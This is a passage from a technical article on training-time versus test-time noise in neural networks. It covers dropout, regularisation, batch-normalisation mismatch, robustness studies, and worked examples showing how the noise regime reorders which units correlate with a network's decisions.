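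- The first is η² times the sum of the squared gradients (∂y/∂xᵢ)², which measure how strongly the output responds to each input value.
- The second is the error, y − t, multiplied by η² and by the curvature of the output. It can be negative, so on its own it could reward a network for bending sharply in the wrong place.

Bishop showed that the curvature term vanishes, to order η², at the minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average of its targets, so the errors cancel when averaged. The remaining term penalises the squared gradient, an example of Tikhonov regularisation, a general method of favouring smooth functions. Training with small input noise is therefore equivalent to training without noise but with this penalty.

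The same expansion applies to noise in a hidden layer if we treat that layer as the input to the rest of the network. The penalty is then the sum of gₖ²σₖ² over the layer's units, and each term is a unit's contribution to the decision under Koulakov and colleagues' second definition. Training with small noise therefore reduces the sum of the contributions that a noise experiment would later measure.

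The network can do this by reducing gₖ for the noisiest units, spreading its dependence over more units, or moving later units into a range where they don't respond to small changes. The last option is clearest for noise added to a unit's summed input, before its activation function. Poole and colleagues found that the penalty then includes the squared slope of the activation function at that input. A rectifier whose input is well below zero has a slope of zero, so small noise there adds nothing to the penalty.

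### Where the approximations fail

With squared error and a linear readout, training with noise on the activations is exactly equivalent, on average, to adding a penalty to the loss. The results for nonlinear networks all assume that the noise is small. Dropout can violate this assumption because its noise can be as large as the activation itself.

Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) note in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* that when an extra unit feeds random numbers into a network, large noise can make the higher terms of the expansion matter as much as the first two, or stop the series from converging. The expansion also needs a correction when noise pushes a rectifier across zero, because the rectifier's slope changes abruptly there. The second-order term may not act as a penalty, since its sign depends on the curvature of the error, which is generally unknown in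 a deep network. For squared error and linear activation functions, however, every term above the second order is zero. Levi and colleagues expect rectifier networks with squared error to behave similarly even for large noise, except at the points where a rectifier switches on or off.

Bishop's cancellation holds only at the minimum, for a network flexible enough to match the average target everywhere, and a real training run may stop well before reaching that minimum. The form of the penalty can also change with depth. According to *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), dropout acts much like a penalty on squared weights in a linear model, but with one hidden layer it leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm adds up how strongly the layers together transmit each independent pattern in the input, so penalising it favours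 networks that transmit only a few patterns.

The theory suggests that a deep network trained with ordinary dropout rates will spread its dependence over more units and respond less to disturbances like those in training. It does not reliably predict how large these effects will be, and experiments are needed to establish whether they occur.

### Does training with dropout change how much a network depends on its units?

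Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used ablation to test what networks learn when trained with dropout. They trained networks with two hidden layers to classify images of handwritten digits at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The researchers then fixed more and more units at zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images.

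All the networks lost very little accuracy until the ablated fraction reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels soon began to fail, so those trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 withstood more ablation than those trained with a rate of 0.1. The networks trained on true labels were much more robust, and their accuracy curves were similar at all three dropout rates.

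Morcos and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a network that memorises can withstand dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, but training does not push it to make more copies than the dropout rate requires. If a network keeps three copies and is trained with a dropout rate of 0.3, dropout removes all three on only 2.7 per cent of training steps, but ablating 60 per cent of the units at random removes all three about 22 per cent of the time. The curves for random labels fit this account, although the researchers did not look for the copies directly.

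For true labels, the results give little sign that the dropout rate mattered. This may be because the task itself encourages redundancy, since many units can detect the same strokes and any of them will help with new digits. But the comparison covered only rates from 0.1 to 0.3. Random ablation also measures only how much accuracy depends on a typical set of units of a given size, so even networks with identical curves could differ in which units matter most.

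The same study found that a unit's responses are a poor guide to its importance. In networks trained on the digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity for one class and the damage caused by ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Anyone comparing networks trained with and without noise therefore has to measure the importance of units in each network.

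*Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, submitted to a 2024 conference, describes ten copies of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Each had a different dropout rate in two late layers, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the rest of the training procedure was the same. Accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.5, and all ten networks scored within 10 percentage points of each other.

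The researchers then switched dropout off and removed between 0 and 95 per cent of the units in the first of those two layers, using ten random sets of units for each lesion size. The network trained without dropout lost accuracy steadily as the lesions grew. Raising the dropout rate during training made the networks more robust up to about 0.7, at which removing a large share of the units reduced accuracy only slightly. Networks trained with higher rates than that broke down under large lesions.

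Dropout in training clearly affected how these networks depended on their units, in contrast to the digit networks with true labels. The contrast might come from the difference in task difficulty or from the wider range of dropout rates in the photograph experiment, which included a network without dropout and much higher rates. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because the study trained only one network at each rate and its error bars reflect only the choice of lesioned units. Some of the difference between neighbouring rates could therefore come from chance differences in training.

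With more dropout, activity in the first dropout layer also varied along fewer independent directions from one photograph to the next, which is consistent with the nuclear-norm result for simpler networks. The ten networks differed most in their late layers, but the earlier convolutional layers also differed, even though they had no dropout. Noise in one part of a network during training can therefore change units elsewhere, because all the layers learn together.

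### Language models trained with and without dropout

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* provides a test closer to current practice. Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters), which learn to predict the next word. They trained the models at different dropout rates, with a single pass through the training text, and compared them on language modelling, grammatical judgements, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

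The models trained without dropout scored better in all four areas. "Early dropout", which applies dropout only during the first part of training, also gave worse results than no dropout. Training made only one pass through the text, so dropout probably had little overfitting to prevent.

The editing experiments give more direct evidence about where a model stores information. Liu and colleagues used two methods to try to change particular outputs of the trained models. MEND uses a small additional network to turn the gradient for one example into a change in the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights unchanged and learns a change to the model's internal activations. MEND worked better on the models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on models trained with and without it.

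Their explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, so an edit to the weights may change some copies and miss others. This agrees with the theory, in which dropout favours spreading a contribution over several units, and with the copying that Morcos and colleagues proposed for memorised labels. The result for ReFT may also fit, since a change to the activations could act after the copies have been combined. But a difference in editing success doesn't show how many copies there are. The models trained with dropout were also worse at language tasks overall, and their gradients might have been less useful to MEND. A direct test would locate the units that support a fact in both kinds of model and count how many an experimenter has to remove before the model loses the fact.

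### A different network

These results mean that we cannot make a noise experiment realistic by training a second network with noise and studying that one instead. The second network may give the same answers, but its weights are adapted to the noise and its units may respond to different things. There is usually no reason to expect unit 37 in one network to have the same function as unit 37 in the other.

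If the original network is trained further with noise, each unit can still be matched to its original counterpart, at least at first, but the weights change. Suppose the original readout gives units A and B a weight of 0.5 each, so that B accounts for half of the response to a change in the image. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in A and 3 in B, further training moves the weights towards 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. An experiment on the retrained network would then correctly find that B supplies only a tenth of the response, even though B supplies half in the original network.

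## What happens when noise is switched on in a network that never saw it?

To study the original network, an experimenter has to leave its weights unchanged and add the noise after training. Layers after the noise may then receive activations unlike any the network produced during training, called off-distribution activations. The harm depends mainly on the size of the noise. Small test-only noise often leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but in one experiment, accuracy fell from near normal to chance when the noise was doubled.

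### Longer vectors and unfamiliar directions

A layer's activations form a vector whose squared length is the sum of the squared activations. If 1,000 units vary independently from input to input, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the vector's length is about √1000, or 31.6, and typically differs from this by only about 0.7. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every unit doubles each unit's variance and raises the length to about √2000, or 44.7. The next layer would practically never have received a vector that long during training. Units in real networks do not vary independently, so their vectors vary more in length, but noise as large as the signal will usually still make the vector unusually long.

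The noise also turns the vector. In 1,000 dimensions, a random disturbance is nearly at right angles to the original vector, so noise of the same length turns it by about 45 degrees. If a normalisation layer then resets the length to 31.6, the turn remains. The layer also multiplies the signal in every unit by 31.6/44.7, or 0.71, so the next set of weights receives a signal 29 per cent weaker, along with the noise.

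With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same noise raises the length only from 31.6 to 31.8, well within the normal range, but it can still move the activity in unfamiliar directions. Suppose that activity during training varied along only 50 independent directions out of the 1,000. Independent noise spreads evenly over all the directions, so 95 per cent of its variance lies in the other 950. As with the linear readout trained without noise, the training errors did not change the weights in those directions, so they may still have their random starting values. These weights had no effect on how the network distinguished its training inputs, but now they pass noise to the next layer.

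### Rectified units turn noise into a shift

A rectifier with an input near zero cuts off the negative half of the noise. The noise then raises the unit's average output even though the noise itself averages zero. If the input without noise is μ and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ, the average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of the given value. At μ = 0 this gives σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. The table shows other cases for σ = 1.

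| Input without noise | Output without noise | Average output with noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

The shift is largest for units at their threshold and almost disappears two standard deviations away from it. The shifts can add up across units. Suppose a later unit receives 1,000 such inputs, all at threshold and all with a weight of 0.03. Its summed input rises by 12σ on average but varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of only 0.55σ. If half the weights are negative, most of the shift cancels. Whatever remains is the same on every trial with that input, so the noisy network's average output can differ from the output of the same network without noise, however many trials are averaged.

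Noise added after the rectifier leaves the unit's average activation unchanged, but it makes a silent unit negative on half the trials, which never happens to a rectified unit in normal operation. The shift in the average appears at the next rectifier instead.

Training with matched noise would let the network compensate, for instance by lowering the constant term (the bias) in the later unit's input. When noise is added only at test time, the network keeps the biases that suited the silent units.

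### Dropout upsets stored statistics

Dropout at a rate of 0.5 keeps a unit's average activation the same but doubles the average of its square. This matters in networks with batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of examples and keeps a running record of them, which the finished network uses instead.

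*Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (2018) works out the resulting error for a batch-normalisation layer that directly follows dropout. If a unit's activation has an average of c and a variance of v across inputs, then with a dropout rate of p its variance becomes

(c² + v)/(1 − p) − c²

For c = 1, v = 1 and p = 0.5, the variance with dropout is 3. If the network was trained without dropout, the stored variance is 1, so switching dropout on makes the normalised activity 1.7 times as spread out as it should be. For a unit with an average of 3 and the same original variance of 1, the variance rises to 11 and the spread is 3.3 times as large as it should be. Units that are always strongly active are affected most, even if their activity hardly differs between inputs.

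The study itself examined the opposite change, in which a network trains with dropout and then runs without it. The stored variance is then too large instead of too small. According to the study's analysis, this error grows from one batch-normalisation layer to the next and also disturbs the averages.

Updating the stored averages and variances used by batch normalization can partly correct for a change in noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, trained networks with dropout, switched it off, and then updated the stored variances without changing the weights. This gave the best accuracy reported at the time for training without artificially altered images on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. Someone adding noise only at test time could likewise update the stored values with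 the noise switched on. That would correct each unit's average and variance, but the noise would still move the activations in directions not seen in training.

Most language models compute normalisation statistics separately for each token, so they have no stored variances that noise could make inaccurate. Noise can still weaken the signal in these models, as described above.

### How much noise can a network tolerate?

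Engineers have measured this because analogue chips, which compute with voltages and currents, are noisy when they run. Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*, trained three kinds of network at eleven noise levels, including zero, and tested them at different levels. The noise multiplied each unit's summed input by a random number with an average of 1. The noise level is the standard deviation of that number, so at a level of 1 the noise was as large as the signal.

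The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For networks trained with noise, it shows the result from the training noise level that did best at each test noise level. All three tasks have ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10 per cent.

| Task | Training | Test noise 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of digits | Without noise | 99.5 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 65.7 | 21.1 |
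| Images of digits | With noise | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 94.6 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Without noise | 92.5 | 91.9 | 88.5 | 78.7 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | With noise | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Digits as pen strokes | Without noise | 94.8 | 88.0 | 49.8 | 23.6 | 15.5 |
| Digits as pen strokes | With noise | 95.6 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

At a noise level of 0.2, adding noise only at test time lowered the accuracy of the two image networks by less than one percentage point. At a level of 1, their accuracy was not far above chance, while the networks trained with noise still gave the right answer on most trials. Choosing the best of several networks for each column slightly favours training with noise, but the gaps at high noise are far too large to be explained by this choice. The best training level sometimes differed from the test level. For images of digits,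 training at 0.5 gave the best results at a test level of 0.2.

Qin and Vucinic also tested networks trained with noise by taking the most common answer over 20 trials. At a noise level of 1, this raised accuracy from 77.7 to 99.5 per cent on images of digits and from 66.9 to 89.1 per cent on the photographs. Taking the most common answer would not correct a constant shift towards the wrong one, so most of these networks' errors must have come from random variation between trials.

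The effect of a given amount of noise depends on the size of the values it is added to. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, to test whether this would protect it from images designed to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 caused a negligible loss of accuracy. At 0.02, noise added only at test time reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Training with noise restored the accuracy, and the researchers could then raise the noise to 0.07, though with some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

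Such a sharp change makes sense if the weights are about as small as the noise. Suppose a unit's incoming weights average near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight adds a quarter as much variance to the unit's summed input as the weights produce. Noise of 0.02 adds as much variance as the weights do, and this happens again in every layer. In a convolutional network, the same noisy weights apply at every position in the image, so the noise doesn't average out across positions.

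According to Dziedzic and Krishnan's rule of thumb, which fits this calculation, a network needs training with noise once the noise reaches roughly the standard deviation of the weights or activations it disturbs. In their networks, the activations had a standard deviation about ten times that of the weights, so the activations could tolerate larger noise. The rule is only approximate, since a noise level of 0.6 already lowered the accuracy of Qin and Vucinic's photograph classifier by 14 percentage points.

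Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) make a stronger claim in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. They write that adding noise only at test time "ruins the accuracy" because it gives the test data a different distribution from the training data. They offer this as a reason for training their own noisy networks with noise, not as an experimental result. The explanation is reasonable, but the results for noise of 0.2 and 0.01 show that a change of distribution can be too small to matter.

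High accuracy also doesn't show that the activations are normal, because a large disturbance inside the network can leave the answer unchanged if the highest output score is far above the others.

### Noise that accumulates over time

The pen-stroke network in the table lost accuracy much faster than the two image networks. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself. Each digit took 50 steps, with fresh noise at each step, so errors could build up. The task and the type of network also differed, so the comparison does not prove that recurrence was the cause.

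*Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (Kolesnikov and Semenova, 2025) studied a more extreme case with noise modelled on an optical device. The recurrent network had 1,000 units with fixed random connections, and training adjusted only the weights from these units to the output. The network learned to predict a chaotic signal. In the harder test, it had to continue the signal by using each prediction as its next input.

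With independent additive noise, the network trained without noise lost the signal completely once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.0014, although the units' activations can range from −1 to 1. Networks trained with matched noise did not lose it completely until the standard deviation reached about 0.14, a hundred times larger.

The connections between the 1,000 units were the same in every case, and the networks differed only in their readout weights, so the unusual activations alone cannot explain the failure. A likely explanation is that many units carried nearly the same signal, and training without noise produced large positive and negative weights that cancelled almost exactly. Such weights greatly amplify independent noise, as the weights of 3 and −2 did in the previous section.

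Training with noise did not always help. In this test, when the noise was proportional to each unit's activity, networks trained with and without noise lost the signal at the same very low noise level.

### Noise shared by every unit

Kolesnikov and Semenova also trained small networks with 20 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. The network trained without noise was again less resistant to independent noise than those trained with moderate noise. With shared noise, where the same random number was added to all 20 units, the network trained without noise lost much of its accuracy, while those trained with noise lost hardly any, even when the test noise was larger than the training noise.

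The formula for a linear readout can explain this. If a random number ξ is added to every unit, the difference between two output scores changes by

ξ × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₀)

Training with shared noise therefore penalises the square of the sum of the weights. When the weights add up to zero, shared noise of any size cancels, and the network can still use the differences between units. Training without noise gives no particular reason for the weights to add up to zero.

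When the noise instead multiplied all 20 activations by the same random number, training with small noise made almost no difference. Multiplying every activation by 1.3 multiplies the differences between the output scores by 1.3, so the highest score remains the highest. Only a negative multiplier would reverse the order of the scores, and that is rare unless the noise is large. The decision variable still varies considerably from trial to trial, even though the answer doesn't.

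These experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so the noise levels at which the networks failed are weak evidence about large language models. The calculations apply more widely because they depend only on how the noise combines with the weights.

### Adding dropout to a finished network

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) made a similar comparison for dropout in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*. They wanted to estimate a network's uncertainty without retraining it. They call dropout "injected" when it is used only at test time, and "embedded" when it is also used in training, as in Monte Carlo dropout. Their networks predicted a number, and they measured uncertainty by the variance of the predictions across trials.

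Injected dropout had a narrow range of useful rates. At high rates, the predictions quickly became inaccurate because the weights had not adapted to missing units. At very low rates, the predictions hardly varied, so the network appeared far more certain than its errors justified. Ledda and colleagues therefore used a low rate and multiplied the variance by a constant, which they calculated on separate validation data as the average ratio of the squared error to the variance.

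The experiments compared injected dropout, which is added only at test time, with dropout used in both training and testing. They covered eight standard prediction tasks, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units and 15 dropout rates from 0.001 to 0.5. Injected dropout was more accurate on average, although results varied between tasks. The networks were so small that training with dropout left them too little capacity to fit the data, and the networks trained this way became less accurate as the rate rose. Test-only noise can therefore give better predictions than matched noise when training with the noise hurts accuracy more than it helps.

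Ledda and colleagues then tried injected dropout in a larger convolutional network that counts people in images of crowds. Over the same range of rates, the network's error grew exponentially, so they used rates between 0.001 and 0.01 instead. Even at these rates, the error rose on three of the five image sets, and on the other two it fell slightly before rising at higher rates. Rescaling the variance greatly improved one measure of its quality, but in most cases the estimated uncertainty still matched the actual errors poorly. The experiment did not include a network trained with dropout, so it does not show how much matched noise would have helped.

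A choice correlation does not need this rescaling, because it does not measure how much the decision variable varies. With enough trials, an experimenter measuring choice correlations can therefore use much smaller noise than someone estimating uncertainty.

However, lowering the dropout rate doesn't make each disturbance small. At a rate of 0.001, a unit's activation barely changes on most trials, but about once in a thousand trials the unit loses it entirely. In a layer of 1,000 units, this removes about one random unit per trial. Low-rate dropout is therefore closer to a series of random ablations than to small Gaussian noise, and the experimenter needs thousands of trials to see each unit removed more than a few times.

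### Removing noise is also a mismatch

A difference between training and test conditions doesn't always make a network worse. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, and this usually helps because it removes a source of error from a network whose weights have already adapted to larger disturbances. Kolesnikov and Semenova's digit network reached only about 35 per cent accuracy when trained with strong independent noise, but about 60 per cent when they reduced the noise at test.

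However, removing the noise harms some networks. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained recurrent networks of 48 units with independent Gaussian noise in every unit at every step. In one task, a network saw the same symbol five times and learned which of two actions the symbol favoured. They then froze the weights and showed the network sequences of different symbols, so that it had to combine several pieces of evidence.

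Networks trained without noise based their decisions on the first symbol alone. Those trained and tested with noise used the whole sequence and chose the rewarded action on about 87 per cent of trials, close to the best possible 92 per cent. Switching the noise off after training greatly reduced their accuracy on these sequences, whereas networks trained with dropout became more accurate when dropout was switched off. Findling and Wyart conclude that the noisy networks had learned to use the noise, for example to move between states in which they would otherwise get stuck.

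This benefit appeared only on unfamiliar tasks. When Findling and Wyart trained and tested networks on the same task, in which the better of two slot machines changed occasionally, removing the noise improved performance.

They also measured how the noise affected the decision. Every unit received noise of the same size, but in the symbol task the difference in output activity between the two actions varied over three times as much for the least reliable symbols as for the most reliable ones. The average size of that difference fell by only 6 per cent. In a slot-machine task with drifting rewards, the noise in the decision also grew with the size of the network's update after each reward.

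Findling and Wyart then added the same kind of noise to networks trained without it. In the slot-machine task, the noise in these networks' decisions did not grow with the size of the update in the same way as in networks trained with noise. They suggest that training with noise adjusts the weights so that the noise averages out when the evidence is strong, but they leave the exact mechanism open. The same noise in every unit can therefore make decisions vary in different ways, depending on whether the network was trained with it.

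## How does the timing of the noise change which units track the decision?

Two networks can do the same task and receive the same noise at test, yet their units can rank in opposite orders by choice correlation. Choice correlation depends on the readout weights, and training with noise leads to different weights from training without it. A readout from two units is enough to show the effect and can be calculated exactly.

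### Two units in opposite order

Units A and B from the earlier example both have a signal slope of 1. Their noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 in A and 3 in B. As before, training without noise from starting weights of zero gives each unit a weight of 0.5, and training with the noise gives about 0.9 and 0.1. (The slight shrinkage from the noise penalty cancels in a correlation.)

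We test both networks with the same noise. In the network trained without noise, a typical fluctuation in A moves the decision variable by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a typical fluctuation in B moves it by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The standard deviation of the decision variable is √(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.58, so the choice correlations are 0.5/1.58 = 0.32 for A and 1.5/1.58 = 0.95 for B. In the network trained with noise, the typical movements are 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, and the correlations are 0.95 for A and 0.32 for B.

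| | A, trained without noise | B, trained without noise | A, trained with noise | B, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of the response to a change in the image | 50% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the decision variable's variance | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Choice correlation | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Choice probability | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

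The choice probabilities use the earlier conversion for Gaussian noise and equally common answers.

Both sets of correlations are correct. In the network trained without noise, B causes 90 per cent of the variation between trials, but A and B each supply half of the network's response to the image. Test-only noise therefore makes B look more important to the response than it is. B is still not an artefactual unit, because it contributes to the response. The next section covers units that supply none of it.

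In the network trained with noise, each unit's share of the variance equals its share of the response, for any number of units, as long as their noise is independent and the weights are optimal. The optimal weights wₖ are proportional to fₖ′/σₖ². A unit's share of the response is proportional to wₖfₖ′ and its share of the variance is proportional to wₖ²σₖ², so both are proportional to fₖ′²/σₖ². The squared choice correlation is the unit's share of the variance, so under these conditions an experimenter can square the correlation to find the unit's share of the response. When noise is added only at test time, the two shares need not be equal.

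The thresholds show the same problem. In the network trained without noise, the whole readout has a threshold of 1.58 points on the dog–cat scale, while A's threshold is 1, so A alone would judge the images more accurately than the network does under this noise. The optimal formula, ϑ/ϑₖ, would predict a choice correlation of 1.58 for A, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

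### When the order changes

When the noise is independent and the weights start at zero, choice correlations are proportional to fₖ′σₖ after training without noise and to fₖ′/σₖ after training with it. If every unit has the same amount of noise, both kinds of training rank the units in the same order, so the reversal in the example requires unequal noise.

If the slopes also differ, two units swap ranks only when their noise levels differ by a larger factor than their slopes do. Suppose A has a slope of 2 and B a slope of 1. If A's noise is 1 and B's is 1.5, their correlations with the decision are 0.80 and 0.60 after training without noise, and 0.95 and 0.32 after training with it, so A ranks first both times. If B's noise is 3 instead, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.83 after training without noise, and 0.99 and 0.16 after training with it, so the order changes.

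An experimenter can create unequal noise unintentionally. With dropout at a rate of 0.5, two units with activations of 1 and 3 would have as much noise as A and B. Gaussian noise of equal size can also become unequal one layer later. If every unit in a layer has noise of 1, a unit in the next layer has noise of 1 if it receives input from one of them with a weight of 1, and noise of 3 if it receives input from nine of them with weights of 1 or −1. Adding equal noise directly to the units under study avoids this source of disagreement.

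When noise is added only at test, the result can still depend on the random starting weights, even in networks that perform the task equally well. Weights that start at 0.8 and −0.4 finish at 1.1 and −0.1 after training without noise. With noise of 1 and 3 at test, the choice correlations are then 0.96 and −0.26 instead of 0.32 and 0.95. B's correlation is negative although its activity rises along the scale towards "cat". Under an optimal readout, a unit's choice correlation always has the same sign as its slope.

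Training with the wrong noise doesn't help. The next table shows the choice correlations of A and B after training with different noise. Each readout starts with weights of zero and is tested under two conditions.

| Training noise in A and B | Weights | Correlations with test noise of 1 and 3 | Correlations with test noise of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.71 |
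| 1 and 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.99, 0.11 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.04, 1.00 | 0.11, 0.99 |

Training with equal noise gives the same correlations as training without noise. Training with the noise in the wrong unit makes the disagreement worse. So knowing that a model was trained with dropout is not enough to interpret an experiment that adds Gaussian noise, because the two kinds of noise can have very different sizes in the same unit.

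### Smaller noise does not remove the effect

Using very little noise doesn't change the correlations in a linear readout, although it keeps the activations close to those the network produced in training. If the noise in A and B is 0.01 and 0.03 instead of 1 and 3, the covariances and the product of the standard deviations both become 10,000 times smaller. Their ratio stays the same, so the network trained without noise still gives correlations of 0.32 and 0.95.

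At that level the decision variable varies by only about 0.016 points on the dog–cat scale, so the noise would almost never change an answer, and an accuracy check would not detect a problem. The reversal happens because the weights are not adapted to the noise. Off-distribution activations are a separate problem, which smaller noise does reduce. In a nonlinear network, large noise can cause both problems because it also changes the gradients.

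Very small noise in training may also fail to change the weights in practice. Once the two weights add up to about 1, only the noise penalty moves weight from B to A, and its strength depends on the noise variance. With noise a tenth as large, plain gradient descent needs about a hundred times as many steps to reach the same ratio. The order of the correlations changes when A's weight passes 0.75 and B's falls below 0.25. If training stops before that point, B will still rank first, even though the noise was matched throughout.

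### Dropout noise that resembles a change in the image

Units in real networks rarely have independent noise. In *Probing the Structure and Functional Properties of the Dropout-Induced Correlated Variability*, Pan, Coen-Cagli and Schwartz (2024) studied the noise that dropout causes in a convolutional network by presenting the same image repeatedly and measuring how the units varied together. Dropout was active both in training and at test, so the study belongs to the matched regime, assuming the dropout rate was the same in both phases.

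The correlations were generally positive, and the noise varied mainly along a few directions. Units close together in a feature map (the grid of units that apply one filter at different places in the image) shared more noise than distant ones. Pan and colleagues point out that recordings from the visual cortex show similar patterns.

Dropout removes units independently, but units in later layers share inputs, which probably explains much of the correlation. If a filter sums a 3 × 3 patch with equal weights, and its inputs have independent noise of equal variance, the noise in two neighbouring units has a correlation of 0.67 because they share six of their nine inputs. Units two places apart share three inputs and have a correlation of 0.33, and units three places apart share none and have no correlation. Real filters have unequal weights, some of them negative, so the actual values will differ.

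Pan and colleagues also compared the noise with the signal, meaning the differences in average activity between images. The noise had much the same directions across images, and these aligned with the main directions of the signal. Such noise is hard to remove because it alters the activity reaching later layers much as a change in the image would.

We can add such noise to the two-unit example by giving A and B the same extra random number on each trial, with a standard deviation of 2. Both units have a slope of 1, so this has the same effect as moving the image along the scale. No readout that responds correctly to the image can cancel it, and the best weights stay in the ratio 9 to 1. The choice correlations become 0.79 and 0.92 in the network trained without noise, and 0.99 and 0.61 in the network trained with noise. The order still reverses, but the two networks now differ much less.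 As the shared noise grows, every correlation approaches 1 whatever the weights are.

Dropout might therefore show a smaller difference between the regimes than independent noise. The correlations would also contain less information about the readout. In the simulations of *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, models based on either correlated noise or selective decoding could reproduce an unusual pattern of choice probabilities in MSTd.

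Pan and colleagues used trial-shuffling to find out whether the correlated noise was harmful. They reordered each unit's activity separately among trials with the same image. This preserves each unit's distribution of activity but combines activity from different trials, which removes the correlations between units. They confirmed that the correlations had reduced the network's accuracy.

How much shuffling helps can depend on the readout as well as the noise. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* shuffled the responses of neurons in a part of the rat brain that receives signals from the whiskers. A readout that pooled these responses improved by an average of 44 per cent, and the benefit grew with the number of neurons. Shuffling had no systematic effect on an optimal readout. So if shuffling helps a network trained without dropout, the reason could be that its weights never adapted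 to the correlations, even if better weights could have cancelled them.

Pan and colleagues' result concerns noise correlations and accuracy. It does not establish which units had the highest choice correlations, or how much of the alignment came from training with dropout. Dropout noise is proportional to a unit's activity and passes through the same weights as the signal, so some alignment seems likely even when dropout is added only after training.

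### Working-memory networks

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring a choice correlation in *Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks had 256 recurrent units. Each network received a cue at one of eight positions on a circle, held the position in memory for a few seconds and then indicated it. The equation for the units includes independent noise of a fixed size at every time step, so the noise appears to have been matched. The inputs were also noisy, so two trials with the same cue were not quite identical.

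Xie and colleagues compared a unit's activity in the last second of the delay with its median activity for the same cue position. They then correlated this difference with the error in the network's response, counting errors towards the unit's preferred position as positive. The response is a continuous angle, so it serves the same purpose as a decision variable.

The average correlation across 114 units was 0.087, small but clearly above zero. It reflects shared noise as well as any unit's own effect, because recurrent units pass their fluctuations to one another and the networks' errors came from a gradual drift of the whole pattern of activity. If the noise had been independent, about 130 units with equal influence would have produced the same value.

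The correlation was positive when the cue was to one side of a unit's preferred position, and weak or absent when the cue was at the preferred position or opposite it. This pattern can arise even if the unit contributes equally to all these responses. At the preferred position, a drift in either direction lowers the unit's activity, so left and right errors both come with lower activity and the linear correlation disappears.

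The experiment gives good evidence for the population average but not for a ranking of units. It used 16 correct trials for each position, and a correlation from 16 trials has a standard error of about 0.26. Averaging over eight positions reduces this to about 0.09, which is roughly the size of the effect. A unit with a measured correlation of 0.2 could easily have the same true correlation as one measured near zero.

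Xie and colleagues also found more delay activity on correct trials than on error trials when the cue was at a unit's preferred position. They attribute most of this gap to differences between networks, since networks with weaker activity made more errors. The comparison therefore does not measure how a unit's activity varies with behaviour within a network. Within a network, activity hardly varied from trial to trial. Its variance was about 0.02 times its mean, a ratio almost a hundred times smaller than for neurons in the prefrontal cortex. But even small variation can produce a clear correlation, as in the two-unit example.

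### When the noise becomes part of the computation

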